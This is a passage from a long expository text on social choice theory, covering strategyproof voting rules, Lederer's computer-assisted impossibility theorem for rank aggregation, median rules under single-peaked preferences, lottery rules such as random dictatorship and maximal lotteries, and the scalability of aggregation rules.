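The rest of the proof adds voters one at a time. Requiring voters 1 and 2 to cast identical ballots turns a rule for n voters into a rule for n − 1 voters. The smaller rule is still strategyproof and still elects any option that tops every ballot, so it has a dictator by the previous step. Suppose the dictator is one of the other voters, whose favourite is a, but the original rule elects b when voter 1 reports P and voter 2 reports Q. If both report P, or both report Q, a wins. When voter 1 reports P, a voter 2 with true ranking P could change the winner from a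 to b by reporting Q, so P must rank a above b. When voter 2 reports Q, a voter 1 with true ranking P could change the winner from b to a by reporting Q, so P must rank b above a. These requirements contradict each other, so the dictator of the smaller rule is also the dictator of the larger one. If the dictator is instead the merged pair, the two-voter case makes either voter 1 or voter 2 a dictator for each list of the others' ballots, and a similar argument shows that it is always the same one.

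Endriss derives the theorem from Arrow's theorem, which implies that any onto, strongly monotonic rule for three or more options is a dictatorship (the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem). Strategyproof rules are strongly monotonic, so the same holds for any onto, strategyproof rule.

### Giving up one premise at a time

If only two options, a and b, can win, a rule can easily be both anonymous and strategyproof. The outcome of an anonymous rule then depends only on how many voters prefer a. If a won with k supporters but lost with k + 1, one of the k + 1 could make a win by claiming to prefer b. A strategyproof rule must therefore choose a whenever a's support reaches some fixed quota. Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers (2025), in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff*, credit Moulin with proving that these quota rules are the only possibilities, and when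 the number of voters is odd, only the majority quota is also neutral. With more than two options, a designer could choose two finalists in advance and ignore the rest, but then any other option would lose even if every voter ranked it first.

The theorem also assumes that the rule picks a single winner without randomness and that voters can submit any ranking. A rule that returns every option ranked first on some ballot gives voters little reason to lie, but it rarely narrows the choice to one option. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its top choice removes any reason to lie, but makes the result unpredictable. If the options lie along a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from a favourite in either direction, as might happen with speed limits, electing the median favourite also gives nobody a reason to lie.

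Giving up anonymity alone gains almost nothing, because when three or more options can win, the only strategyproof rule is dictatorship. For example, a rule that gives the chair two votes and three ordinary members one vote each can still be manipulated.

Most practical rules, including plurality, Borda and Kemeny, give up strategyproofness instead, so at some profiles a voter can get a better outcome by lying. Like-minded voters who all tell the same lie can overshoot, but this risk isn't always present. Slinko and White (2008) show in *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?* that every onto, non-dictatorial rule for three or more options has situations in which a voter has an incentive to vote strategically and knows that it can't backfire, whatever voters with similar preferences do.

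### When the outcome is a ranking

A hiring committee may want a full ranking of the applicants in case the favourite turns the job down. Strategyproofness is harder to define for a ranking rule, because we can't tell from a ballot of abc whether the voter would prefer the outcome bac or cab. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) assumes that voters prefer the outcome that disagrees with their own ranking on fewer pairs of options, which is also how the Kemeny rule measures disagreement. The outcome bac differs from abc on one pair and cab differs on two, so the voter prefers bac. Under this assumption, a ranking rule is strategyproof if no voter can reduce their number of disagreements with the outcome by misreporting their ranking.

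This measure treats a swap at the top of the ranking the same as a swap at the bottom, which isn't always reasonable. Athanasoglou and colleagues repeat an example by Nishimura and Ok in which a professor ranks three job candidates ABC. The rankings BAC and ACB each differ from hers on one pair. But if all three candidates would accept the job, she gets her first choice, A, under ACB and only her second choice, B, under BAC.

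Athanasoglou and colleagues show that the Kemeny rule can be strategyproof with up to three options if we judge strategyproofness by counting disagreements. This requires a suitable tie-break, such as choosing the tied ranking closest to a fixed benchmark. The rule is also anonymous, though the benchmark means it isn't neutral.

This guarantee disappears if voters care mainly about who comes first. The ballots abc, bca and cab produce a three-way Kemeny tie, and a benchmark of abc makes abc the outcome. If the voter with the true ranking bca reports cba instead, the outcome becomes cab. She disagrees with either outcome on two pairs, so by Lederer's measure she has gained nothing. But c, her second choice, now comes first instead of a, her last choice. If the committee hires whoever comes first, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies in full.

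With more than three options, a voter can gain by misreporting, even by Lederer's measure. In Lederer's example, five voters rank the options abcd, cdab, dbac, bcda and adcb. The Kemeny outcome is dabc, which disagrees with the bcda voter on four pairs. If she reports cbda instead, three rankings tie for the fewest disagreements. One of them, cdab, differs from her true ranking on only three pairs, so she gains if the tie-break selects it. Other tie-breaks can be manipulated at other profiles, so no tie-break makes the Kemeny rule strategyproof with at least four options and five voters.

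Lederer's main theorem extends the failure to anonymous ranking rules that satisfy unanimity. This is the first of Arrow's conditions, and it requires the outcome to respect any preference that all voters share. No ranking rule is anonymous, unanimous and strategyproof when m ≥ 5 and n is even, or when m = 4 and n is a multiple of 4.

These conditions on n matter, though the abstract of Lederer's paper omits them. With four options, Athanasoglou and colleagues used a computer to find a rule for two voters that has all three properties. It singles out one option in advance and places it as low as unanimity allows. Lederer reports that such rules also exist for three and five voters. With five or more options and an odd number of voters, Lederer proves impossibility only under a stronger form of unanimity, in which the outcome must rank x above y even if one voter disagrees. The proof fixes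 one voter's ballot, which turns a rule for an odd number of voters into one for an even number, where the main theorem applies. The remaining gaps are of little practical help to a designer, because all common rules satisfy the stronger form once n is large enough relative to m.

Lederer's theorem leaves options other than dictatorship, unlike the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Athanasoglou and colleagues describe "semi-dictator" rules, which adopt one voter's ranking but let the others decide the order of certain neighbouring pairs. For example, the other voters might decide by majority which of the semi-dictator's top two options comes first. These rules are strategyproof, unanimous and neutral, but unattractive for committees.

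Strategyproofness also conflicts with the requirement that a rule return the majority ranking whenever the head-to-head majorities form one, as the Kemeny rule does. Lederer shows that no rule meeting this requirement is strategyproof with four options and at least three voters, whether or not it treats voters equally. The proof by hand for nine voters uses two profiles that differ only in one voter's ballot. Strategyproofness and the majority requirement force the outcome adcb at one profile and dcba at the other. That voter's true ranking is dbac. If she reports it, she gets adcb, which disagrees with her ranking on three pairs of options, whereas lying gets her dcba, which disagrees on two.

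### How a computer proved the main theorem

The proof for Ana and Ben used only a few of their 36 possible profiles. With five options, two voters can produce 120 × 120 = 14,400 profiles, and a rule must assign one of 120 rankings to each. Lederer used a SAT solver for this case, a program that determines whether any assignment of true or false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true.

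Each variable in the formula represents a statement of the form "at this profile, the outcome is this ranking". Profiles that contain the same ballots in a different order share their variables, which ensures anonymity. To enforce unanimity, the program leaves out every ranking that contradicts a preference all voters share. It then adds clauses requiring exactly one outcome per profile. The remaining clauses enforce strategyproofness. For any two profiles that differ in one voter's ballot, these clauses forbid every pair of outcomes that would let that voter gain by lying.

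The formula has 227,880 variables and 59,445,060 clauses, and the solver showed in less than a minute that no assignment satisfies every clause. It did the same for four voters and four options. Any rule with all three properties would give a satisfying assignment, so no such rule exists in either case.

The extension to larger numbers works much like the one for Ana and Ben. Extra options go to the bottom of every ballot in the same order, and each voter can be replaced by several copies. A rule for 20 voters and eight options would therefore yield one for two voters and five options, which the solver has ruled out. The copying also explains the conditions on n, since copying two voters produces only even electorates and copying four produces only multiples of four.

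A proof of this kind is hard for people to check. Lederer extracted a readable version for two voters and five options, but it runs to more than 20 pages and applies strategyproofness over 3,000 times. Manuel Eberl, a co-author of the conference version, therefore verified the whole theorem in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof against a small set of logical rules. Readers who trust Isabelle need only confirm that the formal definitions match the intended axioms.

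### How much a voter can gain by lying

Anonymous ranking rules often fail strategyproofness, and a weaker standard can help show how badly they fail. One such standard forbids only lies that preserve every pair on which the honest outcome already agreed with the voter and correct at least one more. Theorists call it betweenness strategyproofness because the improved ranking would lie between the honest outcome and the voter's true ranking.

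The Kemeny rule meets it for any number of options. Suppose the honest outcome is r, and a voter would prefer s, which differs from r on d pairs and orders all of them as she does. Her honest ballot has d fewer disagreements with s than with r. Since r still won, the other ballots must have at least d more disagreements with s than with r. A false ballot can favour s over r by at most d, because they differ on only d pairs, so her lie can at best produce a tie. Such a tie is possible only if r and s were also tied in the honest count, so a fixed tie-break chooses r again.

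In the five-voter example, the voter with the true ranking bcda gains two pairs by lying, c over d and c over a, but gives up b over c. The weaker standard therefore allows her lie, so it offers little protection if she doesn't care much about the order of b and c.

Lederer also measures how much a voter can gain by lying. A voter's satisfaction is the number of pairs of options on which the outcome agrees with her. A rule's incentive ratio is the largest factor by which a lie can multiply her satisfaction, over all profiles with a given number of options. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1. For ten options, which form 45 pairs, the results are as follows.

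| Rule | Incentive ratio with m options | With 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules such as plurality and Borda | unbounded | unbounded |
| Kemeny | between m(m − 1)/2 − m and m(m − 1)/2 | between 35 and 45 |
| Minimal Compromise | m − 2 | 8 |

The scoring rules do worst partly because the ratio counts any increase from zero as infinite, and under these rules a voter who disagrees with the outcome on every pair can sometimes gain by lying. Under plurality, she can gain agreement on at most m − 2 pairs. Under Borda, she can gain about m²/4 pairs, or around 25 of the 45 when m = 10. Under Kemeny, a voter who disagrees on every pair can't change the outcome, but one who agrees on a single pair can sometimes raise that to 35.

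Minimal Compromise orders the options by the worst position that any voter gives them. Lederer proves that no unanimous rule can have a lower ratio if it scores options by how often they appear at each position. But the rule gives every voter something close to a veto, since a single last place sends an option to the bottom. If a hundred people rank ten options, each option may well be last on somebody's ballot, and then the tie-break determines the entire ranking. The rule makes more sense when a few people rank many options. Four committee members ranking forty applicants can put at most four of them last, and each member is sure to agree with the outcome on a substantial share of the pairs, so they have less to gain by lying.

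## Restricting preferences or using chance to keep voters truthful

Electing the median favourite and drawing a ballot at random are two ways around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem that are both anonymous and strategyproof. But the median works only for a narrow class of questions, and a random ballot can elect an option that most voters dislike.

### Single-peaked preferences

Suppose five committee members have to decide what percentage of a grant goes to repairs. Their favourite figures are 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90. If the committee takes the mean, repairs get 44%. The member who wants 70 can raise the mean to 50 by claiming to want 100. If the committee takes the median instead, repairs get 30%, and that member can't raise the figure by exaggerating.

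This works on the assumption that the members have single-peaked preferences. A voter's preferences are single-peaked if the voter has one favourite point, the peak, and likes other points less the further they lie from it in either direction. Voters may rank points on opposite sides of the peak either way, so someone who wants 30 may prefer 20 to 50 or 50 to 20. The Scottish economist Duncan Black introduced the idea in 1948.

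The same condition applies to ranked ballots. Of any three options on the line, no voter may rank the middle one last. So only the options at the two ends of the line can come last on a ballot, and if three different options each come last on somebody's ballot, no line fits. This happens with the three voters in Condorcet's cycle (abc, bca and cab). The nine voters who ranked abc, bca and cba satisfy the condition when the options are in the order a, b, c. Four of them have their peak at a, three at b and two at c, so the median voter's favourite is b, which is also the Condorcet winner.

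With an odd number of voters, the median voter and everyone to the right form a majority that prefers the median voter's favorite option to any option on its left. The same argument applies to options on its right, so the median voter's favorite wins every head-to-head vote. The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) also proves that majority preferences never form a cycle in this case.

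The restriction is severe, however. With m options, only 2^(m−1) of the m! possible rankings fit a given line, or 16 of 120 for five options and 512 of about 3.6 million for ten.

### Why the median is strategyproof

Let x be the median of an odd number of true peaks. More than half of the peaks lie at x or to its left, so the result can move to the right of x only if at least one of the voters with those peaks reports a point to the right of x. But that voter prefers x to any point further right, because their true peak is at x or to its left. A voter who could move the result to the right therefore has no reason to do so, and the same argument applies to moving it to the left.

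The proof works for groups as well as for single voters. If several voters coordinate their lies and move the median, at least one of them ends up worse off.

### Phantom ballots

Hervé Moulin identified the other rules with this property in 1980. For a fixed line, a choice rule is anonymous, Pareto-efficient and strategyproof exactly when it takes the median of the n reported peaks and n − 1 fixed points. The fixed points are called phantoms because they act like ballots from voters who don't exist. The committee of five has four phantoms to place, and the rule selects the fifth-lowest of the nine numbers.

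| Positions of the phantoms | Result | How the rule works |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 100, 100 | 30 | the ordinary median |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | the lowest peak wins |
| 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 50 stands unless all five want to move the same way |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 40 | a strategyproof substitute for the mean |

An example with five voters shows why there are n − 1 phantoms. Suppose each voter wants either 0 or 100. If they all agree, efficiency requires the outcome they want. Otherwise one, two, three or four of them want 100, and the designer can choose a result for each case, provided that more votes for 100 never lower the result. These four results are the phantoms, and strategyproofness then determines the outcome at every other profile.

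Placing the phantoms at equal intervals makes the result proportional in these extreme cases. If two of the five voters want 100 and three want 0, the result is 40. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) proves that no other strategyproof rule is proportional in this way. It also shows that these phantoms minimise the expected loss if peaks are equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale and a voter's loss is the squared distance between their peak and the result.

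Four phantom votes at 50 move the committee's result from 30 to 50, even though three of the five members want 30 or less. The rule is still anonymous because it counts every real voter the same, but anonymity doesn't restrict whoever places the phantoms, who has almost as many ballots as the whole electorate. A designer who departs from the ordinary median should therefore publish the phantoms' positions and defend them before anyone votes.

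### Where the median stops working

Suppose the member who wants 70% for repairs has in mind a project that can't go ahead with much less. If the project can't go ahead, she would rather spend the money on equipment. She therefore prefers 20% over 30%, and her preferences have a valley. If she reports 0% instead of 70%, the reported peaks become 0, 10, 20, 30 and 90, and the median falls from 30 to 20, so a single voter with such preferences is enough to break the guarantee.

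The designer also has to know the line in advance. If the rule inferred the line from the ballots, voters could change it by misreporting their preferences. Percentages, dates and speed limits have an obvious order, unlike job applicants.

When a question has several dimensions, a natural approach is to take a separate median for each. This remains strategyproof if every voter's preferences are single-peaked in each dimension and what they want in one doesn't depend on the result in another. But the combined result can violate Pareto efficiency even though each median is efficient on its own. Suppose three people are setting budgets for three projects, each from 0 to 100, and each person wants 100 for a different project and nothing for the other two. For each project the reported peaks are 0, 0 and 100, so the median is 0 and no project gets any money. If the voters judge a result by its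 straight-line distance from their ideal, all three would prefer 33 for each project, which reduces that distance from 100 to about 82.

### Drawing a ballot at random

When the options don't fall along a natural line, a designer can use a lottery rule, which gives each option a probability of winning. Strategyproofness then needs a new definition, because a voter's ranking of the options doesn't determine how they compare lotteries. Someone who ranks a above b above c might or might not prefer b for certain to an even chance of a or c.

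Gibbard defined strategyproofness demandingly in 1977. He used a number, called a utility, to represent how much a voter values each option. A lottery rule is strategyproof if an honest ballot gives the voter at least as much expected utility as any other ballot, for all utilities that fit the voter's ranking. Equivalently, for every k, no lie can increase the voter's chance of getting one of their top k options.

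Drawing one ballot at random and choosing its top option meets this standard. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, so voters do best to put their true favourite first. Theorists call this rule a random dictatorship because the voter whose ballot is drawn decides the outcome alone. Voters need not have equal chances of having their ballots drawn.

Suppose there are at least three options and voters rank them without ties. Gibbard showed that random dictatorships are then the only strategyproof lottery rules that are also efficient, meaning that an option never wins if every voter prefers the same other option. Anonymity requires every voter to have the same chance, 1/n, of being the dictator, which leaves exactly one rule. In the nine-voter profile, where a, b and c have 4, 3 and 2 first places, this rule elects a with probability 4/9, b with 3/9 and c with 2/9. The most likely winner is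 a, which five of the nine voters rank last, rather than the Condorcet winner b.

### What happens to compromises

Suppose 50 voters rank a above c above b, and 50 others rank b above c above a. Each voter values their favourite at 1, c at 0.9 and their last choice at 0. Choosing c would give everyone 0.9, but a random dictatorship never chooses c because nobody ranks it first. It gives each voter 0.5 on average.

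A short argument with two voters, Ana and Ben, shows why no cleverer rule could help. It relies on the fact that when a voter swaps two neighbouring options on a ballot, a strategyproof rule can't change the probability of any other option. The swap leaves the set of the voter's top k options unchanged for every k except the one that separates the two swapped options. If the swap changed the probability of choosing an option from one of these unchanged sets, a voter with one of the two rankings would gain by reporting the other.

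Suppose first that Ana reports abc and Ben reports bac. Both prefer a to c, so c can't win. Let a win with probability p and b with probability 1 − p. Two routes lead from here to the compromise profile, where Ana reports acb and Ben reports bca.

- Ana swaps b and c first. This leaves a at p. Both voters still prefer a to c, so c stays at 0 and b stays at 1 − p. Ben then swaps a and c, which leaves b at 1 − p.
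- Ben swaps a and c first. This leaves b at 1 − p. Both voters still prefer b to c, so c stays at 0 and a stays at p. Ana then swaps b and c, which leaves a at p.

At the compromise profile, a therefore has probability p and b has probability 1 − p, which leaves nothing for c.

The loss arises because rankings don't show how good the compromise is. If everyone valued c at 0.1 instead of 0.9, the ballots would look the same, but tossing a coin between a and b would be better than choosing c. In 1980 the Norwegian economist Aanund Hylland proved that asking voters for these numbers doesn't help either, at least without payments. By his result, as stated in *Randomized Mechanisms Beyond Expected Utility* (Brandt, 2026), a strategyproof rule that uses the numbers and is weakly efficient must still be a random dictatorship. If the rule is fully efficient, it must be an ordinary dictatorship.

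Giving up efficiency allows at least one other reasonable rule, which draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them, with a coin toss if they tie. Voters have no reason to lie, whichever pair is drawn. In the nine-voter profile, b wins with probability 2/3, c with probability 1/3 and a never. With m options, a Condorcet winner is chosen with probability 2/m, because it wins whenever it is drawn. According to *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Brandt and Lederer, 2024), no lottery rule that is strategyproof in Gibbard's sense can guarantee a Condorcet winner a higher probability. With twenty options this probability is only 10%, and the rule may well draw two options that everybody dislikes.

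### A weaker standard of honesty

Under Gibbard's definition, a lie succeeds if it would benefit the voter for at least one set of utilities that fits their true ranking. Brandt and Lederer study a weaker standard, which forbids only lies that would benefit the voter for every such set. Many more rules meet this standard, including one that gives each option a probability proportional to the square of its number of first places. In the nine-voter profile, the squares are 16, 9 and 4, so a wins with probability 16/29, or about 55%, compared with 44% under random dictatorship. Using higher powers instead of squares can bring the rule as close to plurality as we like.

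The weaker standard also permits lies that many real voters would want to tell. Suppose a voter ranks c, b, a and values them at 1, 0.9 and 0. Under the rule with squares, an honest ballot gives her an expected value of about 0.42. If she falsely ranks b first, a and b have four first places each and c has one, and her expected value rises to about 0.47. Under the weaker standard this isn't manipulation, because the same lie would hurt a voter with the same ranking who cared little for b. That is a reasonable way to classify rules, but a voter who knows how much she values each option can still gain by lying.

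Another rule that meets the weaker standard elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise picks from all the options with equal chances. It can elect an option even when everyone prefers a particular alternative. Brandt and Lederer conjecture that no rule meeting the standard can avoid such options and still elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. They prove this for rules that give all their possible winners equal chances, when there are at least five options and an odd number of voters, at least five.

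### Voters who like some options equally

Random dictatorship requires every voter to have a single favourite, but in practice voters often don't. When a committee assigns offices, for instance, most people care which office they get but not how the other offices are divided among their colleagues.

The usual extension is random serial dictatorship. It puts the voters in a random order. The first voter keeps only the options they like best, the second keeps their favorites among those, and so on. Nobody gains by lying, all voters have the same chance of coming first, and no option wins if another is better for someone and worse for nobody. The procedure is easy to run, but computing each option's exact chance of winning is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions to a difficult logic puzzle. Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, credits this result to Aziz and colleagues.

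Random serial dictatorship has a more serious flaw, which *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2016) shows with four voters and four options. Curly brackets mark options that a voter likes equally.

- Voter 1: {a, c} above {b, d}
- Voter 2: {b, d} above {a, c}
- Voter 3: {a, d} above b above c
- Voter 4: {b, c} above a above d

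If voter 3 comes first, for example, a and d remain. Voters 1 and 4 prefer a to d, and voter 2 prefers d to a, so the second voter in the order decides. The following table shows how many of the 24 possible orders each alternative wins.

| First in the order | a wins | b wins | c wins | d wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Voter 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
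| Voter 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

So the probabilities are 7/24 each for a and b and 5/24 each for c and d. Tossing a coin between a and b would be better. All four voters would still get one of their favourites half the time, and voters 3 and 4 would no longer run a 5/24 risk of getting their worst option. This holds for any utilities that fit the rankings.

Brandl and colleagues prove that no rule can fix this without giving up another property. With at least four voters and at least four options, no lottery rule that allows ties in preferences is anonymous, neutral, efficient and strategyproof. The theorem uses the weaker standard of honesty, so every anonymous, neutral and efficient rule of this kind has some profile at which a voter gains by lying, whatever their utilities. A rule is efficient here if it never picks a lottery when another, like the coin toss in the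 example, would be at least as good for everyone and better for someone, whatever their utilities. This is a stronger requirement than never choosing an option that everybody likes less than another, but a much weaker one than efficiency for known utilities.

Every rule in this area therefore lacks some desirable property. Random serial dictatorship is not efficient. With a fixed order of voters, the rule is efficient and strategyproof but not anonymous.

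### A proof with 47 profiles, and one with 13

Brandl and colleagues found their proof with an SMT solver, which checks logical formulas as a SAT solver does but can also handle inequalities between numbers, such as probabilities. Four voters and four options produce 31,640,625 profiles when ballots may contain ties. Treating profiles as the same if they differ only in the names of voters and options reduces this to 60,865. That was still too many for the solver, so they started from the four-voter example and added only profiles reachable through a few small changes to the ballots. The solver found a contradiction that uses 47 profiles, and they then checked the whole argument with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

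Brandt and Lederer later found a proof with 13 profiles that takes less than two pages. It begins with the four-voter example above, under different names. In the original names, swapping a with b and c with d turns voter 1's ballot into voter 2's and voter 3's into voter 4's. Anonymity and neutrality therefore require a and b to be equally likely to win, and likewise c and d. Efficiency rules out c and d, so a and b each win with probability one half. The proof then changes one ballot at a time, using strategyproofness and efficiency to narrow down each new outcome. It arrives at a profile where one option must win for certain, although one voter prefers another. By lying, that voter can reach a renamed copy of the starting profile, where the option she prefers wins half the time.

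The first step uses neutrality, and Brandl and colleagues left open whether the theorem holds without it. Apparently nobody had removed this condition by June 2026, when Brandt still listed it. Brandt and Lederer have a result without neutrality, but only for rules that give all their possible winners equal chances. If such a rule meets the weaker standard of honesty and never elects an option when another is better for someone and worse for nobody, its winners always come from the favourites of one or two fixed voters. With three or more voters, that violates anonymity.

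### Rules that return a set of winners

A rule can also name several winners and leave the final choice open. John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz extended the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to such rules. They considered optimists, who judge a set of winners by its best option, and pessimists, who judge it by its worst. Suppose there are at least three options and each is the sole winner at some profile. If neither an optimist nor a pessimist can ever gain by lying, then there is one voter whose favourite is always in the winning set.

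This is milder than a dictatorship, because the set can include other options. But if the rule is anonymous and one voter has this privilege, everyone has it, so the set must include every option that anyone ranks first. In the nine-voter profile, the set contains all three options. A committee could use such a rule to draw up a shortlist, but someone would still have to choose from it, and voters who can guess how that person will choose again have a reason to lie.

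Here too, a weaker standard allows more decisive results. Brandt and Lederer describe a rule that elects any option ranked first by more than half of the voters and otherwise draws with equal chances from all options that at least one voter ranks first. The rule is anonymous and neutral, and no lie raises a voter's expected utility under every set of utilities that fits their ranking. A voter who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome can still manipulate it. Suppose two of five voters rank x first, two rank y first, and the fifth ranks z first, y second and x last. The fifth voter can claim to prefer y, which makes y the sole winner and removes the risk of x.

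### Maximal lotteries

A designer who cares more about efficiency than about truthful voting can use a maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied in detail in 1984. If we draw one winner from a maximal lottery and another from any other lottery, then on average at least as many voters prefer the first winner as prefer the second.

We can find a maximal lottery by treating the election as a game. Two players each name an option, and the player whose option wins the head-to-head vote receives the margin of victory from the other. The best random strategy in this game is a maximal lottery. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) notes that linear programming finds it efficiently.

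If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery elects it with certainty, so b wins in the nine-voter profile. In Brandt's example of a cycle, two voters rank abc, two rank bca and one ranks cab, so a beats b by one vote, b beats c by three and c beats a by one. The maximal lottery gives a probability 3/5 and b and c 1/5 each. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

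The same example shows how a voter can manipulate maximal lotteries. Suppose one of the two voters with the true ranking bca reports cba instead. The majority for b over c shrinks from three votes to one, so all three margins are equal and each option has a probability of 1/3. The probability of her favourite, b, rises from 1/5 to 1/3, and that of her last choice, a, falls from 3/5 to 1/3. She is better off whatever her utilities are, so maximal lotteries fail even the weaker standard of honesty.

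Maximal lotteries do protect against abstention in one sense. If voters prefer whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give them the better result, nobody gains by staying at home, according to a 2019 theorem that Brandt cites. Without chance, no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can guarantee this once there are at least four options and twelve voters. But Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, prove that with four or more options, no anonymous and neutral lottery rule is both efficient and strategyproof when voters compare lotteries this way, even if no voter ranks any options equally.

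Maximal lotteries also have a good worst-case guarantee. Suppose voters and options are points in space, and voters want the winner to be as close as possible. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) reports that the expected total distance from the voters to the winner is at most three times that of the best option. A drawback is that adding a new option can help an old one. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example in which an option that loses a two-way vote, and so has no chance of winning, gets a 1/3 chance when a third option creates a cycle.

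Maximal lotteries also do not necessarily help compromise options or minorities. If 51 voters rank a, c, b and 49 rank b, c, a, then a wins for certain, although everyone would be reasonably happy with c. Random dictatorship would at least give the 49 a 49% chance of getting their favourite. Brandt makes a similar comparison for two options and three voters, two of whom prefer a. Majority rule satisfies 2/3 of the voters, while a random ballot satisfies only 5/9 on average but sometimes lets the third voter win.

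### Whether people would accept a lottery

The obvious objection to all these rules is that people don't want to leave serious decisions to chance. A city that chose its hospital site by drawing a ballot at random might end up with a site that nearly everyone opposes, and telling them the draw was fair would probably do little to satisfy them. The losers would also have to trust that nobody had rigged the draw.

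Defenders of lotteries reply that most ordinary voting rules already use lots to break ties, and that ancient Athens chose many officials by lot. Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, add that important decisions usually have uncertain consequences anyway, and that school places are sometimes allocated by lottery. These replies show that people tolerate chance in some settings, but accepting a coin toss between tied candidates is very different from accepting one between a popular and an unpopular candidate.

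Using chance is easier to justify for repeated decisions than for a single one. Heitzig and Simmons concede that few people would toss a coin to decide which of two newlyweds should run the household permanently. Tossing a coin for each of the couple's many small decisions is more reasonable, because the stakes are lower and the luck evens out. A team that picks a restaurant every Friday could use random ballots for the same reason, and a minority of a third would get its way about a third of the time.

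Sometimes the designer can avoid the draw by treating the probabilities as shares. If the options are projects that share a budget or activities that share a block of time, a project with a probability of 30% can receive 30% of the money. Random dictatorship then means that each voter directs an equal part of the budget to their favourite project. This works only when the options are divisible, so it can't be used to choose a hospital site.

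Heitzig and Simmons also propose lottery rules that leave less to chance by rewarding compromise. In one of them, the Nash Lottery, voters rate the options, and the rule sets the options' probabilities to maximise the sum of the logarithms of the voters' expected ratings. With the two camps of 50 and a compromise rated 0.9, it elects the compromise for certain. The rule isn't strategyproof, but a voter gains little by lying in this example. If she falsely rates the compromise at zero, her favourite gets a chance of about 2% and her own expected value rises from 0.900 to 0.902.

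Their other rule, MaxParC, lets voters support a compromise only if enough others do. A rating of 13 for an option means that the voter will approve of it if fewer than 13% of all voters don't approve of it. The rule then draws a voter at random and elects, from the options that voter approves of, the one with the most approval overall. If everyone gives the compromise a positive rating, it is certain to win.

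Heitzig and Simmons compared these rules with eight others in more than 2.5 million simulated decisions. They measured satisfaction on a scale from 0% for a voter's worst option to 100% for their favourite. Plurality, approval voting, instant runoff and a rule that adds up ratings averaged about 67%, the two new rules 61%, and random ballots 57%. Under MaxParC, the more predictable of the two new rules, the most likely winner had an average probability of about 65%, so the outcome was often quite uncertain. Most simulated voters preferred the results of the majority-based rules, as one would expect, since a majority loses something whenever a minority has a chance of winning.

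Simulation can't show whether real people would accept such results. Ronald Rivest and Emily Shen, computer scientists who recommend maximal lotteries for practical use, write that the public would first have to be consulted and perhaps educated. For a decision aid, the simplest way to find out is to ask the group before the vote whether they would accept whichever option the draw produces. If they wouldn't, the designer should either remove the unacceptable options first or use a rule without chance and accept that some voters may misreport.

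## What scalability means for an aggregation rule

A rule either satisfies anonymity or violates it, and the same goes for strategyproofness. Scalability has no such axiom. A rule scales well if its demands stay manageable as the number of voters (n) and options (m) grows, but there are several kinds of demand, and a rule that is light on one can be heavy on another. The main measures are these:

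- Computing time is the number of steps a computer needs to find the outcome from the ballots.
- Communication is the number of bits, or yes-or-no answers, that voters have to send.
- Summary size is the amount of data a polling station must pass on so that a central office can combine its votes with everyone else's.
- Sample size is the number of randomly chosen ballots that gives a reliable estimate of the full count.
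- Effort is the work each voter puts into a ballot.

These measures can differ widely even with twenty options. A computer can easily keep tallies for all 190 pairs, but checking all 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings at a billion per second would take 77 years. Writing down one ranking takes about 61 bits, so a million ballots fit into 8 megabytes. But a voter may need 62 comparisons or more to produce that ranking, because each comparison of two options yields only one yes-or-no answer. Naming a favourite takes only 5 bits, but the voter still has to consider all twenty options to find it, so the number of bits sent understates the effort.

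Extra options usually cause more trouble than extra voters. Doubling the number of voters from one million to two million doubles the number of ballots to read, but doubling the number of options from 10 to 20 multiplies the number of possible rankings by about 670 billion.

### Storing and merging ballots

Anonymity makes a large count easier, because the counting office only has to record how many voters cast each ranking. With three options, a million ballots reduce to six counts. With twenty options, the office stores counts only for the rankings that somebody cast, and there are never more of these than voters.

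Many rules need even less. Plurality and Borda each need one total per option, and a program can compute these totals by reading each ballot once. Kemeny needs only the 190 head-to-head tallies. Polling stations can merge their totals or tallies by adding them.

Counts from different stations are much harder to merge under instant runoff, which eliminates options one at a time. A station can't tell from its own ballots which options will be eliminated, so it would have to report first-place counts for every set of options that might remain. For twenty options, that is 20 × 2¹⁹, or about 10.5 million counts. Stations can avoid this by sending the ballots themselves or by reporting new counts after each elimination.

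Xia and Conitzer (2010), in *Compilation Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, study the smallest summary of a group's votes that still determines the winner once everyone else's votes are added. A program that reads ballots one at a time needs enough memory to hold such a summary, because whatever it has stored halfway through is a summary of the first half. *Fishing out Winners from Vote Streams* (2015) uses this kind of argument to prove lower bounds on memory.

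### How much voters have to send

An organiser who can ask voters several questions in turn may not need full rankings. Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, studied how many bits voters must send in the worst case under eleven rules, given the best possible series of questions. With n voters and m candidates, plurality needs the fewest, on the order of n log m. Borda needs on the order of nm log m, the same as collecting every full ranking, so choosing the questions well saves little.

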